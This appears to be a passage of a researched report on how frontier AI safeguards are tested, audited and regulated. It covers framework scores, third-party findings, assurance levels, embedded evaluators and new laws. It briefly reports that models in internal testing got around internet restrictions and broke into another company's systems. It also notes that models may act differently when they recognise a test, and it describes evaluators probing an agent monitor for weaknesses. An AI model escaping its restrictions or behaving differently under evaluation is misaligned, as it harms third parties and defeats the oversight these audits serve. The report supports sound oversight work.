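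The survey also found gaps in control coverage. In 148 projects, the agent could run commands on the host computer, and the researchers found no sandbox or similar isolation in 45 of them. In 152 projects, the agent had several routes to similar powers, so a control on one route might not cover another. For example, requiring a person to approve every typed command gives little protection if a plug-in can run the same command without approval. Dai and colleagues present these as situations to review, not as confirmed vulnerabilities.

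They recommend that each powerful route have a test that fails when somebody removes the control. This is good advice because a test that passes with or without the sandbox provides no evidence about whether the sandbox works, however often it runs.

The percentages may be inexact. Language models helped to find and summarise the material, and although people verified the results, the researchers did not measure how often two reviewers agreed. They also could not see controls that run on a company's own servers, and a small project may rely on tests by the company that supplies its model. Even so, the share of projects with adversarial tests, recorded as 5.1 per cent, would still be low unless a great many projects had tests that the researchers could not see. The figure is weak evidence about large companies, which keep most of their code private.

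### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

Large developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that explain how they will identify dangerous capabilities and what controls they will apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria. The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

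The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. A framework scores 0 per cent for a practice it doesn't mention and 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment, and tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33 per cent. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most companies could improve a lot without devising new commitments.

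The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Their findings on safeguards are more informative than the totals:

- No company demonstrated that its safeguards against misuse were sufficient to meet its own thresholds. The best score on this criterion was 25 per cent, which six companies shared.
- No company scored above 10 per cent for setting a numerical target for these safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent.
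- Only OpenAI and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, described a process for outsiders to verify these safeguards, and both left it optional.
- No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

The missing targets are the most serious of these gaps, because a functional test has no pass mark without one.

The low scores for proof show that companies have not committed to producing it, but they may still have evidence. A framework is a policy, and policies don't usually report test results. Stelling and colleagues excluded research papers and reports on individual models because a paper may describe an experiment that the company never repeats, while a framework is a standing commitment. This excluded the evidence about Anthropic's classifiers from thousands of hours of testing in its bug bounty.

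Some results depend heavily on which evidence is considered. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they scored.

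High scores don't guarantee good behaviour either. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without the customary testing report. Stelling and colleagues note that, without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company's practices are better or worse than its documents suggest.

Reports on individual models contain more results, but most come from the developers themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 such reports and finds that developers did 68 per cent of them internally. Some outside evaluators received funding from the developers whose models they helped evaluate.

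### What companies do with outside findings

An outside test reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines how often companies publicly act on the results. It identifies 1,120 separate findings about frontier models in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and testing organisations had published since March 2023.

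Of these, 211 were unfavourable findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. The authors classed 179 as significant risks. For 154 of the 179 (86 per cent), they found no specific and proportionate response publicly documented by the company.

A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that fixed a jailbreak without announcing it would count as not having responded, even though it might have kept quiet because describing the fix could help other attackers. The 86 per cent is therefore an upper limit on how often companies ignored these findings, and the true share could be much lower.

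The Belfer Center's figure is still discouraging for anyone who relies on public evidence. A customer who reads that outside testers broke a safeguard usually can't find out whether the developer repaired it. The testers could check by repeating the attack on the current version, then publish the result. The developer would not have to disclose how the repair works.

Governments did not fill the gap, as the paper reports some use of the findings in policy for 40 of the 211 but binding action in only one case.

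### What an outside assessor adds

A developer that says an independent organisation assessed its safeguards could be describing very different kinds of work. In a 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions of third-party assessment, each of which needs different access.

| Function | What the outsider does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Repeats the developer's tests, or reviews their methods and the reasoning based on them | Test designs, scoring rules and results; a near-identical model if repeating tests |
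| Robustness | Tests the same safety claims by other methods, including attacks | A representative model, with its safeguards on for attack tests; sometimes a version with little safety training |
| Supplementation | Gives the developer's own team expertise or extra capacity | Close contact with the team and knowledge of the system |

The invented classifier caught 960 of 1,000 harmful requests. An assessor who confirms the result by running the same requests will again find a recall of about 96 per cent. This check would expose a mistake in the original calculation, but it would not show that 94 of 100 determined people still got help. A reviewer of the methods might notice that nobody had studied what people do after a block. An assessor checking robustness would write new requests or hire people to attack the classifier. A microbiologist could supplement the developer's work by helping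 to write better test requests.

Supplementation, where an outside expert such as a microbiologist helps with a developer's own test, can greatly improve the test but is not an independent check. The expert may never learn how the developer used the results. A company that describes this help as outside confirmation is overstating its evidence.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documents describe a system's intended design rather than how it operates, and that a review of methods can't find errors that appear only when the tests run. Repeating the tests is also difficult, because the assessor needs the exact prompts and almost the same model, which developers may be unwilling or unable to share.

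### Four levels of assurance

A reader also needs to know how far an assessor had to take the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API; the ability to switch safety classifiers on and off; a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
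| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; the ability to remove every safeguard; safety cases, incident records and staff interviews | Problems in systems the auditors did not sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their internals; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
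| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels describe confidence in an audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

Auditors can run different tests at each level. At AAL-1, an auditor can attack a model with its classifiers on and then off to see how much the classifiers help against those attacks. At AAL-2, the auditor can remove any safeguard and see whether the others compensate. The auditor also confirms that the model being tested is the one the company has deployed.

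Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-1 was already achievable, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible in 2027 if large investments began soon. They estimated, with what they called very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

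### Testing the model or the company

Most outside evaluators have received a nearly finished model through an API, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that this is too late and too narrow. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it gives three reasons:

- Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release.
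- Many risks depend on the controls and procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to an alarm.
- A model may recognise a test and behave differently.

The point about monitors is the strongest. An evaluator could test the final model for a year without learning that the monitor never receives the records of the company's most powerful agents, because the gap is in the company's systems rather than the model. Only someone who can inspect those systems can measure this kind of control coverage.

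A recent failure supports the argument about timing. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even a perfect evaluation of the released model would have come too late to prevent this.

Apollo Research does this kind of work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but evidence from others also supports it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, a control that customers never see, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

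However, working on site is not enough for a thorough review. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, they could not query the model involved or view the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Developers have reasonable concerns about such access. Evaluators may see trade secrets unrelated to their assessment, and may uncover problems that expose the company to lawsuits or bad publicity. Staff who explain systems to them have less time for other work, which could include safety work. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, restricting what they take away, imposing a waiting period before they can join a competitor, and having one employee coordinate the visit. Banks and nuclear plants already accept on-site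 inspection, so the problems seem manageable.

An outsider can examine confidential material and publish only a conclusion, as Apollo Research proposes. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the evaluator is independent. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies still largely control what evaluators assess, who does the tests, who pays and what becomes public.

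The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern. These evaluators should keep full editorial control, and their payment shouldn't depend on their findings. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer redact sensitive details but not unfavourable results, and would have the evaluator state whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

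Companies have begun to host outside evaluators, though with less access than they promised. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting evaluators with access like that of employees. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements, under which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. Their access will be limited, but they may explain the limits publicly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the original promise. That seems correct, although public explanations of the limits will at least help readers judge how far to trust a report that finds no problems.

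### What the law requires

Laws can require a developer to describe its tests, provide the results or submit to an outside check. Most of the new rules for frontier developers rely heavily on such descriptions.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a test. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly the most capable ones) must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

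Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. With some exceptions, they must also "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues point out. The code's evaluations also cover safeguards, including whether they work as planned and whether people can get around them.

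California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers their internal use of AI. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act likewise requires large developers to publish their approach to safety and to report serious incidents.

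Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. Lawmakers modelled it on the California and New York bills, as Dougherty reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their mitigations. They must also hire an independent auditor every year.

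| Rule | Questions it addresses | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Effectiveness, through attack tests and risk assessment | Tests and their results |
| EU code of practice | Function and effectiveness | A description, test results and, with exceptions, an outside evaluation |
| California, SB 53 | Effectiveness | A description and a summary of results |
| New York, RAISE Act | Mainly effectiveness | A description |
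| Illinois, SB 315 | Effectiveness, in the description | A description and an outside audit of compliance |

None of these provisions sets a minimum for test coverage, so a developer could attack its model only in English and still report that it had done adversarial testing. The provisions also do not specifically require developers to test what happens when one control interferes with another.

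Because SB 53 enforces companies' own promises, it also gives them a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer can break a promise to keep jailbreak success below 1 per cent, but it can hardly break a promise that it "may consider appropriate safeguards". Vague language is already one of the main faults that Stelling and colleagues found. A regulator could reduce the incentive to be vague by specifying which numbers a framework must contain.

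The Illinois audit is narrower than news coverage suggested. Edinger (2026) describes it in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* as an audit of safety practices, but the passage that Charnock and colleagues quote calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Unlike a review of public documents, such an audit can reveal that a company did not follow its written procedures. Like NIST's assessments, it would establish whether a company complied but would not measure how much harm the controls prevent.
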